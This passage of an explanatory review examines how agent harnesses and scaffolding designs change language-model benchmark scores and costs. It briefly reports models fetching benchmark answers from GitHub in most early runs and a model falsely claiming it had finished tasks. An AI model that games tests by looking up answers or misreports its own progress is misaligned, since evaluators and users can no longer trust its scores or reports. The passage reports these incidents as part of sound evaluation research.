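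GPT-5 alone scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they did not fit in its context window. OpenCode, an existing coding harness, did slightly better than the one-level recursive design on the first two tests once the researchers put the input in a file. So on those tests the gain came from keeping the text outside the context window, which didn't require recursion. On OOLONG, the recursive design beat OpenCode by four points on 50 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The new design clearly made a difference on OOLONG-Pairs, although that test had only 20 questions and Zhang and colleagues built it.

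The design can also lower scores. On a set of long reasoning problems, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its score on the maths problems from 26.0% to 5.6%. When people added hints about how to divide up the problems, the overall score rose another 15 points to 65.6%, and the model did better in every subject than it had unaided.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It found that the models could overthink and make redundant calls, which used enormous amounts of time and text. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that extra levels of recursion often hurt performance with Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model than GPT-5, because each level gave the model more chances to make syntax errors.

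### Measuring gains in training compute

These results are hard to compare. Eighteen points on school maths and seven points on bug fixing are not the same kind of thing. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain mentioned in the previous section. They define it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the technique.
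2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the amount of compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to reach that second score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

They relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. They usually looked for a case in which a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower limit on the compute-equivalent gain. On GSM8K, for example, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting beat the 540-billion-parameter version without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 540/62 ≈ 9 times as much compute, and the compute-equivalent gain is at least about 9.

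Their review covers five types of what they call post-training enhancements: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and better data for further training. The last type and many of the tool techniques change the model's weights, so only part of the review concerns designs in the sense used here. The table shows some of their estimates.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original | Cost per use |
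|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the input | Language understanding | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Maths and reasoning | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| LATS | Short programs | over 10 | none | 80 times |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | Maths word problems | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| AlphaCode's methods for choosing programs | Programming contests | about 6 | 0.45% | under 2 times |
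| Training to use a calculator, search and other tools | Facts, maths and dates | over 20 | 0.1% | no change |
| Retrieval added to a trained model | Predicting text, best dataset | over 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 times |

Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the work, reports in its summary, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, that some techniques improve capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. This is the result people usually quote. If the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold each year, a technique equivalent to ten times more compute is worth about 1.4 years of that growth (ln 10 / ln 5).

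The 1% figure compares the one-time cost of any extra training with the cost of the original training. It excludes human labour and the cost of running the system. One technique in the review needed people to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each. LATS needed no extra training, but each request that uses it costs about 80 times as much.

### How far to trust the estimates

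Davidson and colleagues say that they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. For example, they estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting in two ways. The first gave 9, but it used PaLM models that had been trained on too little text for their size. The larger model was therefore worse than it should have been for its training compute, which made the technique look better by comparison. The second used Anthropic models that probably did not have this problem, and gave gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. (On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless result.) Some of the drop reflects the tasks, since most of these datasets involved less mathematics.

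The same technique can help much more on some tasks than on others. The model with the calculator and the search engine also had a translation tool, but it did not get noticeably better at translation. Adding retrieval to a trained model had the same effect as multiplying its training compute by 43 on one set of texts, but almost no effect on two others. Extra training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, so a technique that matches a tenfold increase in compute on one test is usually much less useful overall than that increase.

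A large ratio can also mean that more training compute hardly helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from LATS on HotpotQA by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. They took GPT-4 to have about ten times the training compute, and it scored 15 points higher. LATS beat ReAct by 39 points, so they equated its gain to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call the estimate very uncertain because it rests on only two data points. If the two models had differed by 10 points instead of 15, the same calculation would have given about 8,000.

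The gain could not be calculated for most agent harnesses. A language model without tools can't synthesise a chemical or play Minecraft, however much compute goes into its training, so no value of *C*′ exists. The measure therefore works worst for harnesses that let a model act, which are the ones forecasters most want to know about.

The review also relies on published successes, and researchers can choose tests that make their method look good. Davidson and colleagues also note that they could only make an estimate if a paper compared models of different sizes, and researchers are more likely to include that comparison when it makes their technique look better.

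Nobody knew how the gains combine, either. If five techniques each helped as much as 10 times more training compute, and the gains multiplied, together they would be worth 100,000 times more training compute. Davidson and colleagues doubt that the gains multiply, and suspect that each further technique adds less on the same task. They did find high figures for combinations, such as an estimated factor of 1.2 million on one maths test for training on cleaned-up scientific papers plus majority voting. But they consider some of these estimates implausible and attribute this to the simple formula behind them.

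AlphaCode, an earlier version of the programming system described in the first section, is a rare case in which additions were tested one at a time. Its designers added six techniques in turn to a small model and measured how often it solved a problem when it could generate 1,000 programs. The score started at 6.7% and went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. The whole set nearly doubled the score, although three of the six steps lowered it slightly. Most of the steps changed the training, so this is only indirect evidence about harnesses, but it suggests that multiplying separately published gains would be a poor way to estimate their combined effect.

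Davidson and colleagues still expected cheap techniques to keep improving models, because researchers kept building on earlier ones and because larger models often benefited more. But they thought some gains could happen only once. Majority voting, for example, is an obvious idea, and there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. They did not know how much improvement was left.

### Old methods with a new part

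Most of these designs put a language model into a method that computer scientists already had.

| Design | What it borrowed | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation (2020) | Search engines, and question-answering systems that used them | One method for many tasks, built from parts already trained |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | Training on worked solutions | Worked solutions in the input, with no training |
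| Self-consistency (2022) | Votes among several models | A vote among answers from one model |
| ReAct (2022) | Programs that alternate between observing and acting | Written reasoning as a kind of action |
| Reflexion (2023) | Learning by trial and error | Written lessons instead of changed weights |
| Tree of Thoughts and LATS (2023) | Tree search, as in programs that play board games | A model that proposes and rates the moves |
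| AutoGPT (2023) | Task lists with priorities | A model that writes the list and carries it out |
| FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) | Evolutionary search over programs | A model that writes the changes |
| SWE-agent (2024) | Search tools, editors and syntax checkers | Versions of these tools that suit a model |
| Recursive Language Models (2025) | Recursion, and reading large files in pieces | Code, written by a model, that calls models on the pieces |

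A design can add a new principle, meaning a previously unused way of getting more out of a model, or a new combination of known methods. Chain-of-thought prompting is the strongest candidate for a new principle, because it showed that a large model can use its own output as working space when given only examples of how to do so. But Davidson and colleagues mention a 2021 method that had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", and Wei and colleagues present their own method as a combination of two existing ideas. Recursive Language Models may also qualify, though earlier systems had already let models write programs that call other models. The other designs look like new combinations of known methods.

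Combinations can still be valuable, as LATS and AlphaEvolve show. The pattern also gives some support to the idea that many designs are still to be found, because computer science has many old algorithms and a language model could take over part of many of them. However, search engines, voting, tree search and evolution are among the best-known methods in the field, and designers had tried all four by the end of 2023. Later designers can refine these methods, but the untried ones may be less widely useful.

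The list is also too short and selective to show how often a new combination works. It includes designs that became famous, and AutoGPT is on it only because it became famous before it had results.

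## How much does the design matter with current models?

Studies of newer models report different effects from design, but their results are compatible because the researchers measured different outcomes and started from different baselines. One group found that changing the harness can cut the cost of a result a hundredfold, and that harnesses account for more of the variation in their data than models do. Others moved the same model between harnesses and found no reliable difference in how many tasks it solved. On a set of unfamiliar video games, a 2026 harness scored 34 to 41 points higher than ordinary coding harnesses.

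### A hundred times cheaper

The evidence for a large effect comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many models through standard tests of AI agents and records both accuracy and cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine tests in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. On several tests, HAL runs the same model in more than one harness. One is usually a specialist harness that other researchers wrote for that test. Another is often HAL's own generalist harness, in which the model takes every action, even a web search, by writing Python code.

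Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed this leaderboard's data on 18 models. For each test and harness, they plotted accuracy against price and traced the cheapest way to reach each level of accuracy. In some cases the specialist harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They compared this with an earlier estimate that better algorithms make a given level of AI performance about ten times cheaper each year. By that estimate, switching harness is worth up to about two years of algorithmic progress.

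Some of that saving may come from a change of model, because the cheapest model at a given accuracy can differ between the two harnesses. In Kapoor and colleagues' price list, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A harness that lets a cheap model match an expensive one can therefore save a lot of money without making either model a hundred times cheaper to run.

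Gundlach and colleagues then used a regression to compare how much harnesses and models matter. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so they first converted each accuracy *p* into its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. Their starting equation was:

log-odds of accuracy = constant for the test + *b* × log(price) + error

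The equation explained about half of the variation in the data (an adjusted R² of 0.519, where the adjustment penalises extra terms). In two separate refits, adding a constant for each harness improved the fit more than adding a constant for each model. The equation was built up in stages because most harnesses appear on only one test, so a less careful regression could credit a harness for an easy test.

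The result concerns accuracy at a given price. The equation already includes price, so a harness that reaches an ordinary score with a tenth of the tokens gets a high constant. More expensive models also tend to be more accurate, so the price term may account for some of the difference between models that the model constants would otherwise capture.

The answer also depends on which harnesses and models are compared. Adding one very poor harness would make harnesses look more important, and adding one very weak model would do the same for models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a contrary result from a test called *Agents' Last Exam*, where scores varied more between models than between harnesses. Five harnesses running the same model spanned 4.9 points, while twelve models in the same harness spanned 16.8.

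Gundlach and colleagues mostly compare against HAL's generalist harness, and they note that many harnesses would look impressive next to a baseline without tools. They also warn that the specialist harnesses may be overfitted, meaning that their designers tailored them so closely to one test that they would do worse on other work. CORE-Agent, for example, contains prompts about reproducing published research, which is what its test requires. Kapoor and colleagues had to exclude another specialist harness, for airline customer service, because of leaked data.

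The effect of a harness also varied from model to model. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, the specialist harness made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, whose questions require web research, the specialist harness made some models better and others worse. A model that beat another in the first GAIA harness had only about a 58% chance of also beating it in the second.

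### The same model in another harness

Someone who has already chosen a model still has to choose a harness. AI companies adjust their harnesses to their own models, and many users assume that a model solves more tasks in its developer's harness. Arjmandi (2026) tested this assumption in *Harness or Model?*, using tasks that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The tasks came from a set of 256, which included 179 from private code bases and 77 programming-contest problems published after the models' documented training cutoffs.

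The main comparison used 80 of these tasks, with two runs per task in each harness. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex. Both also ran in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from several companies.

| Model | Developer's harness | Neutral harness | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
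| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. But the intervals are wide, and Arjmandi says the results do not establish that the harnesses are equally good. With Opus 4.8, the data are compatible with Anthropic's harness being anywhere from ten points worse to more than seven points better.

The tasks were also not a random sample. In a trial run of Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in Codex, one passed and the other failed on 24 of the 256 tasks. Arjmandi included all 24 in the final 80, so they made up 30% of the comparison instead of 9.4%.

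The average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than the neutral one on the 61 tasks from code bases, but 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems. If half of the tasks had been contest problems, the same effects would have put Anthropic's harness about seven points ahead on average. Arjmandi chose to separate the two kinds of task after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses, so its scores on those problems could not show a difference between them.

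Harnesses that solve the same number of tasks can also differ in speed. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed by then. Opus 4.8 hit this limit in 32 of 160 runs in the neutral harness and in one of 160 in Anthropic's. Eleven of the 32 interrupted runs had already produced a correct solution, so they counted as successes.

### Harness changes and reruns

The same model in the same harness also gives different results from one run to the next. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, varied by up to six points across ten identical runs. They argue that researchers can attribute a difference in scores to the harness only after comparing it with the difference between two identical runs.

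They made this comparison with seven models and three harnesses. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products. The third, mini-SWE-agent, comes from the makers of SWE-agent and gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating the same run changed the outcome, from pass to fail or the reverse, for a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

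No harness was best in every case. Four of the models were tested on a larger set of 445 tasks, and the data ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses. One model also worked on spreadsheets and data analysis. The data ruled out a difference of more than two points on the spreadsheets, and the order of the harnesses on data analysis changed between the first run and the second.

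Small tests therefore provide little evidence about small gains. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a researcher would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Many published gains from new harnesses are smaller than that.

In tests with public tasks, agents with internet access can also look up the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the internet. Even then, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of the larger set in all three harnesses, so a better design could have added only a few points.

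Ramp, a business software company, got a result that leans more towards the developers' harnesses. It ran models both in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, reproduces the largest and smallest losses from its chart:

| Model | Own harness | Command line only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
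| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

These are the extremes, so the other seven of the 13 models in the blogger's analysis must have lost between 0.8 and 9.0 points. That means 12 of the 13 did worse with only a command line. If the two kinds of harness were equally good and the results were independent, a split that favourable to the developers' harnesses would happen less than 1% of the time. The models presumably faced the same tasks, so the results are not fully independent, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation. Stronger models tended to lose less, although that trend was weak.

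Arjmandi's intervals are consistent with a developer's harness leading by up to about seven points, somewhat less than Ramp's three largest gaps of 9.0 to 9.8 points. Ramp found those gaps with other models, so the two studies do not clearly conflict. A developer's harness may well add a few points on coding tasks with some models. None of these studies supports a general gain of 20 or 30 points from switching between mature coding harnesses.

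### Similar scores at very different prices

Harnesses that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different amounts of text. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate varied by no more than eight percentage points between harnesses, but the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

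Liu and Han traced the differences in cost to the fixed instructions that a harness sends with every call, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But the lighter harness is not always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its growing history made it use the most tokens of any harness. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. With Opus 5.5, the cost gap was under 10%.

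Databricks, a data and AI company, ran a test on its own code base and also found a large difference in efficiency. Pi, a harness from another developer, sent about a third as much text per turn and finished the tasks in fewer runs. Databricks warns against concluding that one harness is always cheaper.

According to corrected figures, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. Arjmandi first reported ratios of 2.6 and 1.8, but withdrew them after a later check showed that the software had counted some tokens twice. The corrected figures for Opus 4.8 are still uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no record of their usage.

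The large differences in cost help reconcile Gundlach and colleagues' findings with the studies that found nearly equal scores. If two harnesses solve the same tasks but one uses 40 times as many tokens, choosing the cheaper one hardly changes accuracy but greatly increases accuracy per dollar. That is a major improvement for someone who pays for a million tasks a year. It matters less to a forecaster who wants to know whether AI systems will soon do things they cannot do today, except where the lower price makes longer attempts affordable.

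### Games without instructions

The best recent case for a gain in capability comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has up to seven actions but isn't told what they do, what the objects mean or how to win. In one game, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target, and moving markers rotate it on the way. People and AI agents both have to learn such rules by trying things.

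The score rewards agents that finish levels in few actions. ARC Prize compares the agent's actions on each level with those of people who were playing for the first time, and squares the ratio:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a human needs 10 actions to finish a level and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 0.25 on that level. An agent that needs 30 scores 0.11, and one that never finishes scores zero. If all levels counted equally, an agent could score about 63% either by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human or by matching the human on 63% of the levels and failing the rest. A large gap in score can therefore mean that one agent solves many more levels, or only that it uses fewer actions.

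In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games from its semi-private set, which it does not publish. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context window.

Both scores appeared on the same day, so the 37-point gap does not reflect progress over time. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. The higher score better indicates what the model can do when the harness suits it. The two totals alone don't show how much of the gap comes from solving more levels and how much from using fewer actions.

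### Turning the rules into a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness specifically for learning unknown rules. An ordinary coding harness lets the model keep written notes about a game, but notes can be vague, and details get lost as the harness shortens the history. In Schema, the model writes its theory of the game as a computer program, which a harness can test. It works like this:

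1. The model writes a program that takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen. The program can also keep track of things that are not visible.
2. The harness replays every move of the game so far and lists the moves where the program's prediction was wrong. The model uses these failures to revise the program.
3. The model sets a target, and a standard search algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that reaches it inside the program. This uses no actions in the real game.
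4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each new screen with the prediction. While they match, it continues without another model call. At the first mismatch, it drops the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened.

In one level, the program predicts that a key will stay orange, but the key turns blue. The harness stops, and the mismatch shows that the model's rules are missing something that changes colours. In step 3, the model can also plan towards a target other than winning, such as visiting an object to find out what it does.

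Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games. They compared it with two ordinary coding harnesses, Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. In both, the model could write notes, run code and use a command line.

| Model | Ordinary coding harness | Schema | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 34.4 |
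| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 34.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 40.5 |

Squaring the score accounts for only part of this gain. Fable 5 won 14 of the 25 games in Claude Code and all 25 in Schema. Sol at maximum effort went from 15 wins to 25. In Schema, Fable 5 used 57% as many actions as the human baseline across all 183 levels.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the harness one at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions. The complete harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the replay check, 59.2% without the search tools and 52.4% without the check after each action. When the model had to write its rules in prose instead of code, it scored 58.8%. The four losses add up to about 59 of the original 72.9 points, so the parts probably depend on one another.

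Examples from the games show how search tools and the check after each action help. In one level, the agent without search tools had rules that fitted every past move, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. With search, it took 65. Because the score squares the ratio, that difference could multiply the level's score by almost 13. In another level, the agent without the check after each action assumed it could refuel repeatedly at the same station. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy.

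Like most of the earlier designs, Schema is a new combination of existing methods. Zeng and colleagues cite work from 2006 on writing programs by correcting them with counterexamples, and the harness uses old search algorithms such as breadth-first search. Schema is therefore good evidence that people were still finding valuable combinations in 2026, several years after the best-known methods had been tried.

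### Public games and private games

Schema's 99.2% and Astra's 99.9% are hard to compare directly because they come from different models on different sets of games. Schema's score comes from public games. A harness's designers can study these games while they build it, and a later model may have trained on material about them. Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so they are better evidence of performance on new games.

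Prior exposure to the games probably doesn't explain all of Schema's gain. Opus 4.8 gained the most, and Arjmandi's records list its training cutoff as January 2026, two months before the games came out. The ordinary coding harnesses also ran the same models on the same games, so prior exposure would have raised their scores too. Without results on unpublished games, it is harder to rule out that the Schema harness was overfitted to the published ones.

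Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games in DiG-bench, a benchmark of text games with hidden rules. In one game, the agent tries strings to discover which ones satisfy a secret rule, then has to classify new strings, losing a life for each mistake.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Games won in the basic harness | Games won in Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
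| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

Schema's lead shrank from eight games to two as the model did more reasoning, so extra computation could replace much of what the design added. But Schema also cost less per completed level, an estimated $3.40 across the three settings, compared with $4.00 in the basic harness. It cost more on early levels, while the model was working out the rules, and less on later ones, where the model could reuse those rules.

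### How bare is the baseline?

Studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. In Zeng and colleagues' study, models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official basic harness, which offers no extra tools. The ordinary coding harnesses, which provide notes, code and a command line, raised every model to at least 45%. A study that compared Schema only with the basic harness could have credited the new design with a gain of 66 points or more, even though at least 25 of those points were already achievable with an ordinary coding harness.

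A poor connection between a harness and a test can have the same effect. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), in which one harness scored 19.1% on bug fixing with minimal software linking it to the test and 73.4% with the full version, using the same model and general approach.

This explains why comparisons with bare baselines give larger gains than comparisons between finished products. It doesn't explain why Schema beat Claude Code and Codex, which are finished products, or why mini-SWE-agent kept up with Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests even though it has only a command line. But a model can use a command line to search files, edit them and run programs. How much a design adds depends on whether the baseline lacks something the model needs for the task.

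### How unfamiliar is the task?

Current models have been trained on huge amounts of code, so bug fixing is familiar work even when the code base is private. The code usually comes with tests and error messages, which the model can use to check whether its idea was right. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules are unfamiliar, and the model can check a theory only by using up actions. Schema adds a way to check theories without new actions, by replaying the past moves. These differences probably explain much of why a new design helped so much more with the games than with the coding tasks.

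However, even when a task is unfamiliar to the model, a harness helps only if its design addresses whatever is limiting the model. Zeng and colleagues note that earlier harnesses had added little on DiG-bench, even though its rules are just as unknown to the model.

A similar pattern shows up with memory. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), Sydney Lewis tested a method that shortens old tool results as the context window fills. According to Arjmandi and Liu and Han, the method roughly doubled success in a small context window of 20,000 tokens and did almost nothing in a large one, a difference that an average over both would hide.

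Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all run a model in a loop with access to files and a command line. Their similar scores in the coding comparisons suggest that people already know several adequate ways to run a model on familiar coding work. These scores are weak evidence about a design that does something none of the three does.

### How well do the model and harness fit?

A harness can also help one model and hurt another. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode did eight to nine points worse than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode did 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent. Qwen seems to have done worse with OpenCode because OpenCode ended the attempt when a response reached the maximum length, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue. Raising the limit appeared to help, but the improvement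 could have been due to chance.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) found more extreme cases among coding harnesses that AI systems had written. One harness scored 0.094 with GLM 5.3 and 0.366 with MiniMax M3, while another scored 0.435 and 0.072. The first harness copied a broken tool request back into the conversation, and the company hosting the model then rejected every later call. The second accepted the model's false claims that it had finished. These are ordinary bugs that only certain models trigger, and a programmer could probably fix each one without inventing anything.

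Training could fit a model more closely to its harness. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust both together, which competitors could not easily copy. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing research. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, Claude Code and Codex also beat the researchers' own harness on average with the same models. But the harnesses had unequal budgets, so some of that lead may reflect extra computation.

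Training a model on one harness can make it dependent on that harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. The leading commercial models don't show dependence on that scale. Opus 5.5, for example, passed 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

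Fit therefore explains some sudden failures and may explain a developer's advantage of a few points, as in Ramp's results. It may also explain part of the gap between Astra's two scores, because the better score used features that OpenAI had designed. It is a poor explanation for Schema's gains, which were at least 34 points with models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

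## How much of the gain is only extra computation?

Most designs call the model more often than the baseline does. LATS, the tree-search design from 2023, used about 80 times as much computation as a single answer. But using that computation to repeat the same request would probably raise the score too. To show that the design itself improves the score, researchers need a matched budget, meaning that both methods get the same amount of computation and the same feedback.

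Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.3 and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

Extra attempts help the user only if something can pick out the right answer. With a test that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the user gets a right answer the full 83% of the time. Choosing at random leaves that figure at 30%. A majority vote gives between 16% and 54%, and does better the more the wrong answers differ from one another.

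The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard. If a model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, its average score is the same as if it had a 30% chance of solving each task, but repeated attempts don't raise it.

### Trying again in 2024

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this criticism in *AI Agents That Matter*. They compared two simple methods with LATS, Reflexion and a debugging agent called LDB, all of which run the model's code and try to improve it after a failure. "Retry" repeats the request up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests that come with the problem. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature setting, which makes the model's output more random. The table shows their results with GPT-4 on the 164 problems of HumanEval.

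| Method | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB did as well as warming but cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved no more problems than a single attempt. The earlier result in which GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 did not replicate here either. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 80.4% of the problems and cost nearly five times as much as GPT-4 alone.

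GPT-4 already solved almost 90% of these problems in one attempt, so no design could have added much. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection would help on harder tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) makes a similar comparison for systems that evolve programs, as AlphaEvolve does. One baseline samples many programs independently and keeps the best. The other samples a batch, runs it, and includes some of the working programs in the input for the next batch. In every setting, at least one baseline matched or beat the purpose-built system on the same budget. In a search for mathematical bounds, changing the set of programs to search improved the results, and simple and complicated systems then did about equally well.

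### Rewriting the harness or just repeating the task

The most direct recent test concerns harness evolution, in which an AI system repeatedly tests and rewrites a harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They compared four ways to spend five attempts per task, all starting from a harness with nothing but a command line:

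- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and submits one of them.
- Sequential refinement gives the model a summary of its last attempt before it tries again.
- Harness evolution attempts every task once, has a model rewrite the shared harness based on the records, and repeats this.
- Per-task revision rewrites the harness after each attempt at a single task, for that task only.

The model judged its own work in one condition, while in the other, software tests provided feedback and selected the final answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged across the three models.

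| Method | Without tests | With tests | With tests, at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task revision | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did no better than a single attempt, and GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. Small differences mean little here, because GPT-5.4 mini's single-attempt score was 59.4% in the first condition and 56.9% in the second, even though its harness had not changed.

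With tests, parallel sampling beat harness evolution by 82.0 to 69.7, but this comparison understates harness evolution because the tests were used to choose among five attempts for parallel sampling, while the 69.7 reflects single attempts. If a success in any of five attempts counts for every method, the gap shrinks to three points. Per-task revision then beats parallel sampling but remains slightly behind sequential refinement. Feedback from the tests was therefore useful, but rewriting the harness made no better use of it than summarising the last attempt for the model.

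Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Opus 4.6 made little difference to this. Per-task revision solved 94.4% of the tasks at least once and sequential refinement solved 93.1%, a difference that Wang and colleagues consider within normal variation.

These results also fall well short of what the formula predicts. If all tasks were equally hard, with *p* = 0.676, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time. Parallel sampling reached only 82.0%, because some tasks are much harder for the models than others.

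The comparison leaves out a possible advantage of harness evolution. An improved harness needs only one attempt at each new task, while parallel sampling needs five, so even a modest improvement would be valuable if it carried over to new tasks. To test whether it does, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version using another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution, though a test with only 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points.

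This may be because most of the edits in per-task revision recorded fixes that don't help with many other tasks. For example, in one task the agent had to recover a damaged database, but it opened the database before copying it and destroyed a log file it needed. Per-task revision added a sensible rule to copy the files first, and the next attempt succeeded. The hardest tasks remained unsolved despite these edits.

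### Long games give the opposite result

The same researchers then ran tests on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. They started from VISTA, a harness built for visual games, with its notes switched off. Sequential refinement kept this harness fixed, while per-task revision let the agent change it during the game, either by writing notes only or by also writing tools and reusable instructions.

| Model | Fixed harness | Notes only | Notes, tools and instructions |
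|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

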